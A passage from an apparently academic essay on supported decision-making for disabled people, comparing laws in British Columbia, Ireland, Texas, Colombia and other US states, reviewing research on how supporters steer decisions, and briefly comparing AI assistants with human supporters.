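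Several of these clauses seem to fit guardianship better than support. A limit of "the shortest time possible" makes sense when someone else has power over a person, but it is odd for Jack, the oncologist with early Alzheimer's disease, who will need more help every year. When Canada ratified the treaty in 2010, it declared that it understood Article 12 to permit substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. It also reserved the right not to review every measure regularly where people could already seek a review or appeal. The Committee reads the whole paragraph as describing safeguards within a system of support.

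The wording somewhat favors Canada's reading, since the delegates left the question of substitution open. But the clause can also make sense for supported decision-making if the time limit applies only to a supporter's legal powers. Jack's friends could keep explaining things to him for the rest of his life, while Yolanda's permission to see his bank statements would lapse unless he renewed it.

### What the Committee requires

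Paragraph 29 of the General Comment sets out nine requirements for any system of supported decision-making, some of which concern access. States must make support free or nearly free, and must help to create it for people who have no relatives or friends to ask. The Committee holds that the duties in Article 12 apply from the moment of ratification, so states may not delay. A state also cannot refuse to provide support because the burden would be too great, though it can refuse other adjustments for that reason. Few states, if any, have met this standard.

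Other requirements give the person control of the relationship. The person may refuse support and may change or end the relationship at any time. The right to end it may be hard to use for someone who depends on a supporter to write letters and make telephone calls, since that person might need a second supporter's help to dismiss the first.

Third parties may challenge a supporter only for departing from the person's will and preferences. A bank clerk could challenge Luis, Ana's supporter, if Ana asked for one account and he ordered another, but not because the clerk thought Ana had chosen a bad account. The Committee does not specify who should hear the challenge or what happens to the decision in the meantime.

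The other items on the list limit what the state may do. Access to support must not depend on an assessment of mental capacity, and officials must not treat someone's use of support as a reason to limit other rights. For example, a registrar could not refuse to marry a couple because one of them had a supporter. The Committee also warns that systems of support "should not over-regulate the lives of persons with disabilities". This warning is in some tension with the demand for safeguards in all processes relating to legal capacity, which national laws have resolved in different ways.

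### Four national laws

In British Columbia, the supporter is a representative, who may make decisions as well as help with them. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament, calls a landmark overhaul, came into force on 26 April 2023. It abolished wardship, under which a court took over a person's affairs, but existing wards leave wardship only after a review of their circumstances. Texas passed the first US statute on supported decision-making agreements in 2015. Colombia went furthest. Its Law 1996 of 2019 ended the court procedure for stripping disabled adults of legal capacity and presumed that they all have it.

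| | British Columbia | Ireland (co-decision-making) | Texas | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may serve | An adult of 19 or over, a public trustee or, for money, a trust company or credit union; paid carers only if close family | A relative or friend with an established relationship of trust | Any adult | Someone with no pending lawsuit or conflict of interest with the person |
| What they may not do | Make a will for the person or consent to non-therapeutic sterilisation | Make the decision alone | Decide for the person | Represent the person without an express mandate or a court's authority |
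| Duty owed | Honesty, good faith and a prudent person's care | Follow the person's wishes unless serious harm is reasonably foreseeable | Loyalty and good faith, without self-interest | Follow the person's will and preferences, with diligence and honesty |
| Who checks | A monitor for some agreements about money; the public trustee | The Decision Support Service, through registration and yearly reports | No routine check; people who know of the agreement must report suspected abuse | A notary or conciliator at signing; a judge for court-ordered support |
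| How it ends | Written notice from the person, or events such as a spouse's separation | Either party can end it | Either party can end it, as does an official finding of abuse by the supporter | The person can end it at any time by a formal act; five years at most |

These laws give supporters different amounts of power, so their safeguards are not directly comparable. In Texas, a supporter may not make decisions for the person they support, while a representative in British Columbia may. The same duty of care would protect the person being represented less, because a representative can get more wrong than a supporter can.

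Under Colombian law, a person with a formal support agreement covering certain transactions must use that support when making them, or a court can annul the transaction. The rule protects people from swindlers who approach them alone, but it also means that someone who signed an agreement because he wanted help with contracts can no longer safely sign a contract without that help. This is hard to reconcile with the right to refuse support at any time, even though he can cancel the whole agreement.

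### British Columbia's representatives and monitors

In British Columbia, an adult who cannot make a contract or manage their own health care can still make a standard agreement. Anyone judging whether the adult can do so must consider all relevant factors, including whether the adult:

- communicates a wish to have a representative make decisions, help with them or stop making them;
- shows preferences and can express approval or disapproval of other people;
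- is aware that the representative may make choices that affect them; and
- has a relationship of trust with the representative.

A man who cannot explain what a pension is could meet all of these criteria through how he responds to his sister. The Act still relies on a test of capability, which the Committee would dislike, but the test concerns the relationship more than the person's reasoning.

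The representative must consult the person as far as is reasonable. If following the person's current wishes would be unreasonable, the representative must follow the wishes the person expressed while capable, then the person's known beliefs and values, and finally, if those are unknown, the person's best interests. That last step fits one part of the Committee's corrected definition of substitute decision-making, so even this much-praised law allows some substitute decision-making. A standard agreement cannot authorise a representative to refuse care needed to keep the person alive, or to physically restrain the person over their objection. A broader agreement can authorise both, but the person must be able to understand its nature and consequences.

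An agreement that covers routine finances must name a monitor, a third person who checks on the representative, or the financial part is invalid. The monitor must make reasonable efforts to find out whether the representative is fulfilling their duties, and may visit and speak with the supported person at any reasonable time. Nobody who has custody or control of the supported person may hinder the visit. A monitor who suspects a breach can demand accounts and a report from the representative, must tell the supported person the reason for the suspicion, and must inform the province's Public Guardian and Trustee if the suspicion remains. If the monitor dies or resigns, the representative's authority normally stops until a replacement takes over or a court decides that the supported person does not need one.

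The agreement does not need a monitor if the representative is the person's spouse, or if two or more representatives must act unanimously. The second exception makes sense because the representatives can watch each other. The exception for spouses is harder to defend. The wives in *Etridge* complained of pressure from their husbands, and a spouse usually has more opportunity than a friend to misuse the person's money unnoticed.

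Requiring a monitor is also hardest on isolated people, the people for whom the Committee wants states to create support. A widow with one trusted friend can make that friend her representative, but then she has nobody left to act as monitor. British Columbia lets her appoint the Public Guardian and Trustee or a trust company for her finances instead, so she has to choose between an institution she doesn't know and a friend who has no authority over her money.

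Anyone may file an objection with the Public Guardian and Trustee on the ground that someone used fraud or undue pressure, that a representative is neglecting the person, or that the use of the agreement is clearly inconsistent with the person's current wishes, values, beliefs or best interests. The trustee must review the objection promptly and can investigate, appoint a monitor or go to court. Relatives who merely disapprove of a decision can object by citing best interests. But a court can override the person's wishes only if the person is incapable and the order is in their best interests, and it must give reasons.

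### Ireland's tiers and its Decision Support Service

Ireland's levels of support depend on how much difficulty a person has making decisions. The Southern Star's *Know Your Rights* (2026), a newspaper guide to the Act, lists five arrangements. At the lowest tier, the person chooses a decision-making assistant and the decisions they want help with. The assistant supports the person, who alone makes the decision. At the middle tier, the person and a co-decision-maker decide jointly. At the highest, a court appoints a decision-making representative to decide for someone it finds unable to decide even with a co-decision-maker. The other two arrangements, enduring powers of attorney and advance healthcare directives, let people plan for a time when they may lose capacity.

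Higher tiers carry more oversight. A co-decision-maker must register the agreement with the Decision Support Service and report to it every year. The Service can investigate complaints, send visitors to meet the people involved and take cases to court. This fits the proportionality requirement in the last sentence of Article 12(4), since a supporter who can block a decision affects the person's rights more than one who can only explain it. The top tier would not satisfy the Committee, because the court can appoint a representative whom the person does not want.

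The lower tiers have attracted few people. Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, a guide for healthcare professionals, reports 202 decision-making assistance agreements and 185 co-decision-making agreements since April 2023, compared with 5,422 enduring powers of attorney and 2,014 court orders appointing representatives. The two kinds of agreement make up about five per cent of the total, and the court orders outnumber them by more than five to one. Former wards probably account for some of the court orders, and many people get help from relatives without signing anything. Even so, most arrangements made under the law so far appoint someone to decide for a person rather than help that person decide.

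Hayes Solicitors suggests that few people know about the lower tiers. Inconvenience may also deter people from using them. Family Carers Ireland's *CarerAid Project Report* (2024), which draws on free legal clinics for carers, lists confusion about what supporters do, a hard-to-use online portal, and delays in processing arrangements. It also notes that relatives who applied on behalf of someone with diminished capacity got no legal aid.

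In 2024 the Service took over 18,000 telephone calls and supervised 1,047 decision supporters, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Foley and Minister of State Naughton welcome the 2024 annual report*. A later Government of Ireland announcement, *Minister of State Higgins welcomes independent report*, puts the number of registered arrangements at over 7,000. These figures measure workload but do not show how often supporters misuse their position or how often the Service finds out.

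Texas has no register of supported decision-making agreements, so nobody can count them. Virginia reports on its agreements every year, but its *Annual Report on Supported Decision-Making Agreements* (2025) still recommends exploring other sources of data. It also recommends that legislators clarify each party's responsibilities under an agreement.

### Kohn's review of the US statutes

Kohn published the first systematic review of the US statutes in 2021, when ten states and the District of Columbia had them. Every statute gave legal status to a signed agreement and to the supporter it named. Kohn argues that this approach does little for disabled people and exposes them to exploitation.

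According to this argument, the statutes did not create a right to support, because people could already ask a friend for advice, and a state that tried to forbid it would probably violate the constitutional protections for speech and association. The statutes also did not give people a right to have others accept their decisions. In most of these states, the only new right a supported person gained was to have the supporter keep their information confidential, while supporters and third parties gained much more.

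In Alaska, Delaware and Nevada, a supporter can enforce a decision without the supported person's involvement or consent. The supporter can tell a landlord or clinic what the person decided and insist that the landlord or clinic act on it. The person may have since changed their mind without any of them knowing.

Most of the statutes also protect third parties who rely on an agreement in good faith. If a bank pays out on a supporter's word and the supporter was lying, the account holder may be unable to sue the bank. Texas also requires third parties to rely on an agreement, with no stated exceptions. North Dakota and the District of Columbia impose a similar duty but make an exception for suspected abuse. Kohn worries that these rules encourage third parties to accept what a supporter says, because a clerk who accepts it is legally protected, while one who refuses on a suspicion may be breaking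 the law. Nevada's statute protects people who follow "the direction of a supporter", even though supporters are not supposed to direct anyone under that law.

Most state laws place weak duties on supporters. The strictest duty they could impose is a fiduciary one, which requires trustees, lawyers and others to put someone else's interests before their own. Texas imposes this duty on supporters. Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island require only the care that people ordinarily use in similar circumstances. North Dakota bars supported people from suing a supporter for ordinary negligence. Without these limits, a court could find from the relationship itself that a supporter was a fiduciary, so the statutes removed a protection that some people might have had. Guardians have long been fiduciaries, so in some states a supporter can owe a weaker duty than a guardian does.

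Several states also made agreements hard to end formally. In Alaska, the person needs two witnesses or a notary, and must notify the supporter in person, by certified mail or electronically. Indiana, Louisiana and Rhode Island require a written revocation, which some of the people who most need support cannot produce. Even after a valid revocation, a dishonest supporter could keep showing a copy of the agreement to people who don't know it has ended.

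Kohn compares supported decision-making agreements with durable powers of attorney, which people have abused so widely that critics call them a "license to steal". A person must have capacity to sign a power of attorney, and the agent is normally a fiduciary, but most of the new statutes required neither capacity nor a fiduciary duty. They also set no minimum training or meaningful character standards for supporters, although guardianship reformers had spent decades introducing such checks.

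### The supporter who blocks a friend

Kohn illustrates the enforcement power with a supporter who dislikes one of the supported man's best friends. After a quarrel, the man says he no longer wants to see the friend. The supporter blocks the friend's number, removes the friend from the man's social media and tells the friend not to visit. Most people who say this make up within a week or two, often because the other person rings, but here the friend cannot ring. The man doesn't know what the supporter has done, so he has no particular reason to say he has changed his mind.

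In a second version, the man never wanted to end the friendship. The supporter keeps raising the subject until one day, perhaps after another quarrel, the man agrees to end it. The supporter then enforces that decision. Before he agreed, the supporter could ask him to reconsider as often as they liked, but afterwards nobody asks him to.

A supporter who has the man's telephone can block a number in any state, with or without a statute. Legal status matters more when the supporter has to go through someone else, such as a receptionist at the man's group home who would otherwise ask him whether he wants the visitor. A supporter with an agreement and the power to enforce decisions can tell the receptionist that the man has already answered.

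The example also shows why it is not enough to ask whether a decision was the person's own when they made it. In the first version, the man made the decision himself, and the supporter neither threatened nor deceived him and reported it accurately. The harm comes from treating a remark made in anger as permanent. A legislature could prevent much of this harm by requiring the supporter to check with the person again before enforcing anything, and by giving priority to what the person said most recently.

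In the same situation, British Columbia's law would allow an agreement to give the representative authority over the man's friendships, because it counts contact with other people as part of personal care. But the representative must consult the man about his current wishes, and the friend can raise an objection with the Public Guardian and Trustee. The right to object is valuable because the friend is the person most likely to notice that something is wrong. A monitor might notice too, but the Act requires one only when an agreement covers money.

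### Advocates' replies and later laws

Defenders of the statutes answer that a right is of little use if nobody honours it. Devandas Aguilar reported to the UN Human Rights Council that even people who have never been under guardianship face restrictions, because others assume they lack legal capacity or need someone to validate what they do. A bank that fears a lawsuit will turn away a customer with Down's syndrome and tell her to come back with a guardian. The American Civil Liberties Union, which Kohn cites, argues that a formal agreement would let doctors, bankers and lawyers accept the customer's decision without that fear. On this view, immunity means the customer loses a claim against the bank that she might never have used, but she gets an account.

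This is a good reason for some immunity, but a weaker reason for protecting a clerk who accepts a supporter's word without speaking to the customer. A law could protect third parties who act on what the person says, with the supporter present to help, and leave them responsible if they rely on the supporter alone. Advocates reply that some people communicate in ways that only a supporter can interpret. Kohn points out that the provisions are not limited to those people. The evidence on facilitated communication is also a reason for particular caution when only a supporter can interpret what the person is communicating.

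Some advocates opposed fiduciary duties because they thought the duties would deter people from becoming supporters. This concern is reasonable, since a neighbour who helps with letters may not want a trustee's legal obligations. But the Texan duty mainly requires supporters to act loyally and avoid self-interest, and someone who would refuse to promise that may not be a suitable supporter. A law could also impose the duty only on supporters who handle money or have access to private records.

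Advocates also hope that the statutes will make supported decisions seem normal. But a woman with an intellectual disability told Kohn she feared that if her state passed such a law, doctors and others would be less willing to listen to her and would expect her to bring a supporter. British Columbia law addresses this fear by forbidding anyone to require a representation agreement as a condition of providing goods or services.

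State legislatures have continued to pass these laws despite the criticism. By April 2026, at least 24 states and the District of Columbia had comprehensive statutes on agreements, according to *State Supported Decision Making Laws and Court Decisions*, a state-by-state survey. At least 40 states and the District mentioned supported decision-making somewhere in their laws. Kansas joined the first group that month, when the governor signed an act that lets adults make agreements with one or more other adults (Kansas Governor's Office, *Governor Kelly Signs Bipartisan Bill Establishing the Supported Decision-making Agreements Act*, 2026). The Massachusetts Legislature was still considering *An Act relative to supported decision-making agreements for certain adults* (2025) in August, when a House committee recommended an amended version.

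Many states have also passed laws closer to what Kohn recommends, which is to bar courts from removing people's right to decide if they can decide with support, and to make support easier to get. At least 18 states now require courts or people seeking guardianship to consider supported decision-making first. This requirement gives supporters no powers and helps people who have never signed an agreement. At least 23 states recognise support in their rules on organ transplants, so a hospital cannot turn someone down because they would need help with decisions. New Mexico's 2025 act sets up a public programme for agreements. The New Mexico Aging and Long-Term Services Department's *Governor signs Supported Decision-Making Act* (2025) describes this as an alternative to guardianship, although the programme belongs to the state's Office of Guardianship.

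Two changes in 2026 suggest that legislators have become more worried about supporters. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0663* rewrote the purpose of the state's law so that it begins with protecting vulnerable adults from exploitation. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 5485* (2026) would have given immunity to anyone who followed a supporter's direction. According to an analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the bill would also have created a programme to help people make and end agreements, with resources for anyone who believed that a supporter was overstepping. The act that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) eventually passed instead set up a working group, whose tasks include finding ways to protect people from supporters' financial and ethical conflicts of interest.

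### Dignity of risk and the cost of monitoring

One response to Kohn's criticisms would be to add a monitor, a register and an annual report to every agreement. The main objection is based on dignity of risk, the idea that respecting people includes letting them take risks and make mistakes. Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, popularised the phrase in a 1972 article. He thought that well-meaning staff and relatives were protecting people from the ordinary dangers of adult life, and that so much protection was itself degrading.

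A man who wants to travel across town by bus without his support worker might get lost. But if nobody ever lets him go, he will not learn the route, and he will spend his life in the company of people whose job is to watch him. Other adults get lost too, and nobody forbids them to take the bus. It would be callous to let him go without a phone or directions on where to change, but the possibility that he will get lost isn't a sufficient reason to stop him.

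Dignity of risk concerns the risks people choose for themselves. It doesn't justify tolerating the risk that a supporter will steal from them, because nobody chooses that risk and it makes no one freer. Safeguards can avoid much of the apparent conflict between safety and freedom by checking the supporter's conduct rather than the wisdom of the decision. For example, a monitor who finds that a woman has spent £300 on concert tickets should ask whether she wanted them, whether she received them and who has the change, but not whether the concert was worth the money.

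In practice, the two are hard to separate. To find out who has the change, the monitor must read the woman's bank statements, and will learn about the concert, the takeaway meals and the donation to a church her family dislikes. Most adults never have to show anyone such things. Some people would spend differently if they knew somebody was looking, even somebody who never commented. Kohn raises a similar objection to the reporting duties in Texas, Indiana and Rhode Island. If anyone who knows of the agreement must report suspected abuse, a supported person cannot be sure that a conversation with a lawyer or a priest will stay private.

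Too little monitoring also restricts people's freedom. No inspector checked on the man whose friend could not reach him, and this left him more exposed to his supporter. He would have had more control over his friendships if someone had occasionally asked him, without his supporter present, how his friend was.

The best compromise in these laws seems to be letting people choose who checks on their supporter, as British Columbia does, and matching the level of checking to the supporter's power, as Ireland does. A supporter who only explains letters might need no oversight beyond the person's right to dismiss them, while one who can move money should keep accounts that somebody else reads. Neither these checks nor a register would catch a supporter who has no formal powers but controls someone through affection or habit. The only people likely to notice are those who know the person well and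 still get to see them.

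## What studies of supported decision-making have found

Legislators wrote most of these safeguards with little evidence of how supporters behave. Researchers have studied whether support gives people more control over their lives and how often supporters steer their decisions, but have answered neither question well. Most of the research on people with intellectual disabilities consists of interviews, which can show how steering happens but not how often. The best evidence of a benefit comes from psychiatry, where helping people plan for a crisis has reduced compulsory hospital admissions.

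### Supporters in Canada

Canada was the first country to give supported decision-making a legal form. For *A process of decision-making support*, Browning, Bigby and Douglas (2020) interviewed and observed seven people with mild to severe intellectual disabilities and 25 of their supporters in two Canadian provinces. How supporters responded to a person's will and preferences depended on the experience and character of both, the quality of their relationship, the setting, and the decision and its possible consequences.

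A supporter who is happy to let a man choose his own clothes may take over when he needs an operation, and a check on the supporter's character would not reveal this. Supporters with representation agreements in British Columbia told Browning that the agreements' benefits were mostly practical, such as recognition by third parties. Few had been offered training.

Seven people are too few to show how often supporters follow someone's wishes. But the researchers watched people making decisions, which most studies in this field have not done.

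### Parents who steer and workers who try not to

In *Providing support for decision making to adults with intellectual disability*, Bigby, Whiteside and Douglas (2019) collected detailed accounts of steering from 11 parents and 12 disability workers in the Australian state of Victoria. They asked about particular occasions because people tend to answer general questions the way they think they should.

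One mother's daughter was keen to go on holiday to Bali. The mother knew her daughter disliked heat, beaches, animals and spicy food, so she told her they would visit a monkey forest and a zoo, eat spicy food and go to the beach. The daughter decided not to go. Everything her mother said was true, and the daughter might well have hated the holiday, but her mother had picked the facts to get that answer. Another parent admitted presenting information "in such a way that we knew what decision she would make".

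Other parents stalled. When a man of 50 asked when he could marry a woman of 32, her mother suggested waiting until her daughter was 50, when he would be 68.

Some of the steering was towards independence rather than caution. One mother wanted her daughter to move into her own flat in five to eight years, and let her browse an estate agent's glossy booklets so that the idea would grow on her. Some parents who employed support workers replaced any who did not share their goals for their son or daughter, which also removed the people most likely to suggest something different.

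The workers tried to be neutral, as Scope's guidance recommends, and knew how hard that was. One noticed that a man had switched to drinking the same coffee as the worker. Another said that when a man asks for baked beans on toast and his support worker doesn't feel like cooking them, he gets spaghetti instead.

Both groups overrode people's decisions when they feared for their safety. One woman refused to have her pacemaker's battery replaced because the appointment clashed with a barbecue at work. Her mother warned her that she would drop dead, and when that failed told her, "I'm your mother and you'll do as you're told". The mother's reaction is understandable, but rebooking the appointment might have avoided the argument. Workers also worried about the consequences for themselves, and one said that at the back of your mind you wonder whether you will end up in the coroner's court.

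Victoria had no formal scheme for people with intellectual disabilities, and few participants had heard of the debates about Article 12, so the study does not test what trained supporters do under an agreement. But these parents and workers seemed sincere in endorsing people's right to decide, and many still steered the people they supported. They had volunteered for the study, so they probably cared about the subject more than most supporters do. We don't know what the daughter thought about Bali, because the researchers did not interview the people receiving support.

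### How common steering is

Two reviews suggest that steering is widespread. *Decision making by people with intellectual disabilities* (García Iriarte, Beltrán Arretxe and colleagues, 2024) reviews 33 articles and describes overriding people's preferences as common in them. Its research team includes people with intellectual disabilities. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 81 papers, of which 69 were qualitative and only 11 explicitly concerned supported decision-making. People with intellectual disabilities valued help with decisions but sometimes felt that others underestimated them or pressed them into choices. In one study, many older people said they had retired because their carers asked them to.

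These findings cannot be used to calculate how often supporters override the people they support, because an article counts as evidence of overriding whether the supporters it describes did so once or every day. Researchers who set out to study restrictions are also likely to find some.

The most direct evidence in Casey and colleagues' review comes from recorded conversations between staff and the people they supported. Antaki and colleagues found staff ignoring people's suggestions, leading them to a particular answer, or offering them a choice while already getting on with something else. The question about blue or green shower gel is similar to these techniques. Recordings are better evidence than interviews here because staff can't leave out exchanges they have forgotten or would rather not mention.

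Supporters' descriptions can also be misleading. In a survey about contraception, parents and staff reported using supported decision-making, but the person they supported rarely had the final say. If researchers had asked only whether people received support, they would have counted these cases as successes.

Some steering causes no visible disagreement. García Iriarte and colleagues describe studies in which people accepted restrictions on their diet and bedtime as being for their own good, or adopted a supporter's opinions and decided accordingly. These people may truthfully tell an interviewer that they make their own decisions.

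The evidence on how families affect people's control over decisions is mixed. García Iriarte and colleagues cite research in which people had less control when their relatives were more involved in their daily lives. Casey and colleagues cite an Irish survey in which people who lived at home had more opportunities to make decisions than those in residential care. These findings could both be right. A parent who is always there may control more decisions than one who visits at weekends, but fewer than an institution with a fixed timetable.

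Supporters can sometimes help people by narrowing their options. Casey and colleagues report that, in research by Carney and others, parents who offered fewer options or drew attention to one of them made people more comfortable and kept them from feeling overwhelmed. Pressing someone to try something can also turn out well. In Browning's Canadian study, a reluctant client came to enjoy swimming after a support worker kept taking them. The worker persisted because a doctor had advised swimming and because the client usually resisted new things before coming to like them.

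A worker who was wrong about the client would have felt just as sure at the start. But the client could find out whether the worker was right by going swimming, whereas the daughter who stayed at home could not find out whether she would have liked Bali. Steering people towards a new experience seems easier to defend than steering them away from one, provided they can stop if they don't like it.

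### Training supporters

Training might help if supporters often steer people without noticing. Christine Bigby, Jacinta Douglas and others have built a course around the La Trobe Support for Decision-making Practice Framework, which sets out seven steps. Supporters get to know the person, describe the decision, understand what the person wants from it, and refine it to fit constraints such as cost. They then consider whether it needs a formal process, help the person reach the decision and any smaller ones that go with it, and help carry it out, finding an advocate if necessary.

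In one evaluation included in Casey and colleagues' review, eighteen Australian parents attended a one-day course and then had up to six mentoring sessions by telephone. The researchers interviewed all but one of them at least four times. Parents said the course made them notice how many decisions they were making themselves. One mother realised that her daughter had a job because she, the mother, thought work should be part of her daughter's life. Several parents began asking friends, support workers or other relatives what they thought the son or daughter wanted, which would make it harder for any one supporter to control the conversation.

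One father in the study had a daughter who communicated mainly through her actions. When she did not want to go up to bed, he started waiting a couple of minutes before offering his hand again, and kept doing this until she took it. He also reported that she had become more stubborn about leaving the house when she didn't want to go. Her stubbornness is one of the study's more convincing signs of change, because it made his own life harder.

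The parents were describing their own behaviour to the team that had trained them. The team did not observe them at home, interview their sons and daughters, or compare them with untrained parents. So the course may have changed how these parents talked about decisions more than how they made them.

Two reviews of pilot programmes in several countries, cited by García Iriarte and colleagues, reported mostly positive outcomes for the people supported. Training made supporters more confident and gave them better strategies, but the programmes had trouble recruiting supporters.

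Supporters can also complete a course without accepting its main idea. *Supported decision-making interventions in mental healthcare* (Francis, Johnson and Wilson, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians received training on sharing power with their patients. Afterwards, more than 40 per cent still believed that the balance of power should favour the clinician.

### People with serious mental illness

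Hyseni and colleagues interviewed people who received support rather than relying on their supporters' accounts. The team, which included Elyn Saks, recruited people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder in New York and California. The article reports 31 participants in its text and 34 in its table. Twenty-two completed all four interviews between mid-2019 and the end of 2020. At the second interview, each participant brought a main supporter, usually a partner or close relative. They used a list of 35 kinds of decision, from paying rent to getting married, to identify where they wanted help, and then drew up a plan.

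Participants did not follow their plans closely. Only one in five used support in every area they had chosen, and most used it for whatever came up. Many had already been doing something similar. Before making a plan, 64 per cent said they consulted supporters about important decisions, and a woman called Erin said she already "kind of" used the method. The plans may therefore have added less than the participants' satisfaction suggests.

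In a study by Hyseni and colleagues, 96 per cent of participants were satisfied or very satisfied with supported decision-making at the third interview, and 86 per cent were at the fourth. The share who were dissatisfied with how they used support rose from none to 15 per cent, or about three people in this small group. The researchers suggest that stress during the COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed, but they had no data on the cause.

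Ninety-five per cent of participants wanted their psychiatrist or physician to make the decision in an emergency. They wanted supporters to help them ask questions, understand the answers and stay calm. This fits Peterson, Karlawish and Largent's view that deferring to someone can be an autonomous choice. The finding does not show support for forced treatment, because someone can want a doctor to decide without wanting to be overruled. Two of the four research sites recruited their own psychiatric patients, who may have been more inclined than others to trust doctors, or to say that they did.

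The supporters sat in on the last three interviews, so a woman who thought her husband interfered too much would have had to say so in front of him. The people who dropped out also differed from those who stayed, as none of the 12 who left early had a job, while 6 of the 22 who finished did. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether people would have grown just as satisfied from four talks with a sympathetic interviewer alone.

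Participants had some problems that no supporter could solve. Many lived on disability benefits and could afford few places to live, and help with comparing flats is of little use to someone who has only one to consider. Mary, who was 57, said of her latest home that "they just moved me; I had no choice".

### Advance directives and compulsory admission

The strongest evidence that support changes what happens to people comes from a randomised trial in Lyon, Marseille and Paris. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) followed 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all been hospitalised involuntarily in the previous year. About half received an advance directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental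 distress who is employed to support others. The researchers thought peer workers would be less likely than clinicians to exert undue influence. The control group received information about directives and could write one without a peer worker from the study.

Over the next year, 27.0 per cent of the people offered help had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the control group, or roughly one person fewer for every eight offered help. The offer seems to have had less effect on whether people entered hospital at all. In the group offered help, 70 people were admitted, compared with 79 in the control group, which was not a significant difference. However, 17 of those 70 had only voluntary admissions, while all 79 in the control group had at least one compulsory admission.

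People in the group offered help also scored higher on an empowerment scale, averaging 16.8 out of 100 compared with 10.2, and reported fewer symptoms and better recovery. Quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups. These results are less certain than those for compulsory admissions, because about a third of participants missed the final interview, while the researchers had admissions data for everyone.

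How the help worked is less clear. Of the 196 people offered it, 107 wrote a directive and 29 used one in a crisis. The people treating them followed the directive in 22 cases. Even if all 22 directives had prevented a compulsory admission, they would not quite account for the difference of about 25 people between the groups. Thinking about a crisis in advance may have led some people to seek treatment sooner. Psychiatrists also knew which group each patient was in, and may have tried harder to reach agreement with those who had been offered help.

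Psychiatrists had judged all the participants able to make decisions when they joined the trial, which excluded anyone under tutorship, the stricter of two forms of guardianship in France. Few people would have put these participants under guardianship. The trial therefore cannot show what support would do for people more likely to be put under guardianship, who are at the centre of the dispute over Article 12.

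Other trials have mostly had similar results. Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of five trials, in which advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25 per cent. Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024), in a second article called *Supported Decision-Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, count three recent trials in which planning for a crisis worked better than usual treatment, but two of these are reports of the French trial. An earlier trial of joint crisis plans, which patients draw up with clinicians, found no significant difference, though the clinicians had problems putting the plans into practice.

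Fewer compulsory admissions do not necessarily mean less coercion overall. Francis and colleagues describe an intensive care unit where staff secluded patients a third as often after introducing care plans. Each seclusion lasted much longer, but in a less restrictive setting. Staff may also disregard a plan. In another study, 4 of the 13 people with joint crisis plans who went into hospital experienced coercion despite having explicitly asked staff in their plans to avoid it.

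### Control, abuse and regret

The two articles by Francis and colleagues report on the same 140 publications, only a few of which deal directly with control. Most concern final decisions shared by the patient and clinician. Francis and colleagues found relatively little research on supported decision-making in the stricter sense, where the patient decides. Most samples had fewer than 100 people, and researchers had rarely repeated one another's experiments.

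Only two studies measured independence or control. In one, people who had help with planning treatment did better than a comparison group. The other reported an improvement but did not test whether it could be due to chance. Control was nevertheless among the benefits that patients mentioned most often in interviews. Researchers measured quality of life much more often, although no patient mentioned it when talking about recovery. One patient felt less independent after drawing up an advance agreement, because the process had revealed how much power professionals had over hospital admissions. That person may have gained a more accurate view of their position, but a questionnaire about feelings of control would record the change as harm.

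Abuse by supporters has had even less attention. Francis and colleagues group the outcomes under self-harm and suicide, symptoms, recovery, hospital admissions, coercion by health professionals, and engagement with treatment. Theft by a supporter would not appear under any of these headings. Casey and colleagues include courses that taught people with intellectual disabilities to recognise abuse and stay safe, but these courses do not show how much abuse there is. Hyseni and colleagues asked participants, while their supporters were listening, whether they wanted help making sure that nobody was taking their money. Of the 19 who answered, 17 per cent said they did.

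Regret comes up mostly in passing in these studies. In one study that Casey and colleagues describe, people with intellectual disabilities said they sometimes needed help because of poor decisions they thought they had made. To find out whether support leads to fewer such regrets, researchers would have to ask people again months later, without their supporters in the room, and compare them with people who had decided alone or had a guardian.

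The controlled studies in Francis and colleagues' review compared help with planning to usual treatment or another treatment, not to guardianship, so they cannot show whether support gives people more control than guardianship does. *Project DECIDE II*, a randomised trial in dementia, will test support for people making decisions about their future care. It will measure some of what is missing: people's autonomy, how conflicted they feel about their decisions, and how closely their preferences match those of the person who may later have to speak for them.

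## How far an AI assistant resembles a human supporter

Suppose Luis is at work when Ana receives the bank's terms. She photographs them and asks an AI assistant (a conversational AI system that advises a user or acts for them) what "overdraft" means. It gives her roughly the explanation Luis would have given, and will rephrase it more simply as often as she asks. The assistant can therefore explain things as a supporter would, although explaining is only part of a supporter's role.

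The laws and theories of supported decision-making expect a supporter to be someone the person has chosen, who knows them, keeps to a limited role and puts their interests first. The person can dismiss the supporter, who also has to answer to other people. An AI assistant easily meets some of these conditions, only appears to meet others, and barely meets one or two.

### Choice and the limits of the role

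Ana can choose an assistant at least as freely as she could choose a supporter, since she can try several in an afternoon. But Jack chose Yolanda because he knew and trusted her, whereas Ana would be choosing a product whose maker decides most of how it behaves and can change or replace it later without telling her.

Jack also limited Yolanda's help to decisions about money. A general-purpose assistant has no such limit unless someone sets one, so a conversation that begins with overdrafts can end with whether Ana should leave her boyfriend. She can decide what to ask, but nobody has agreed with her in advance which subjects the advice should cover.

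Limits matter more when an assistant can act as well as advise. In *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants considered a scenario about Riley, a disabled employee who had posted that she might forget to update a draft. They were generally comfortable with an AI system offering her a reminder. They were more hesitant about it contacting her teammates to arrange a working session or putting the session on the calendar, because this could commit her to help she did not want at that moment. They wanted her to decide each time, even if she had saved a preference for such help. The same problem arises in Kohn's example of the supporter who blocks a friend, where something a person said once becomes a standing instruction.

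### Knowing the person

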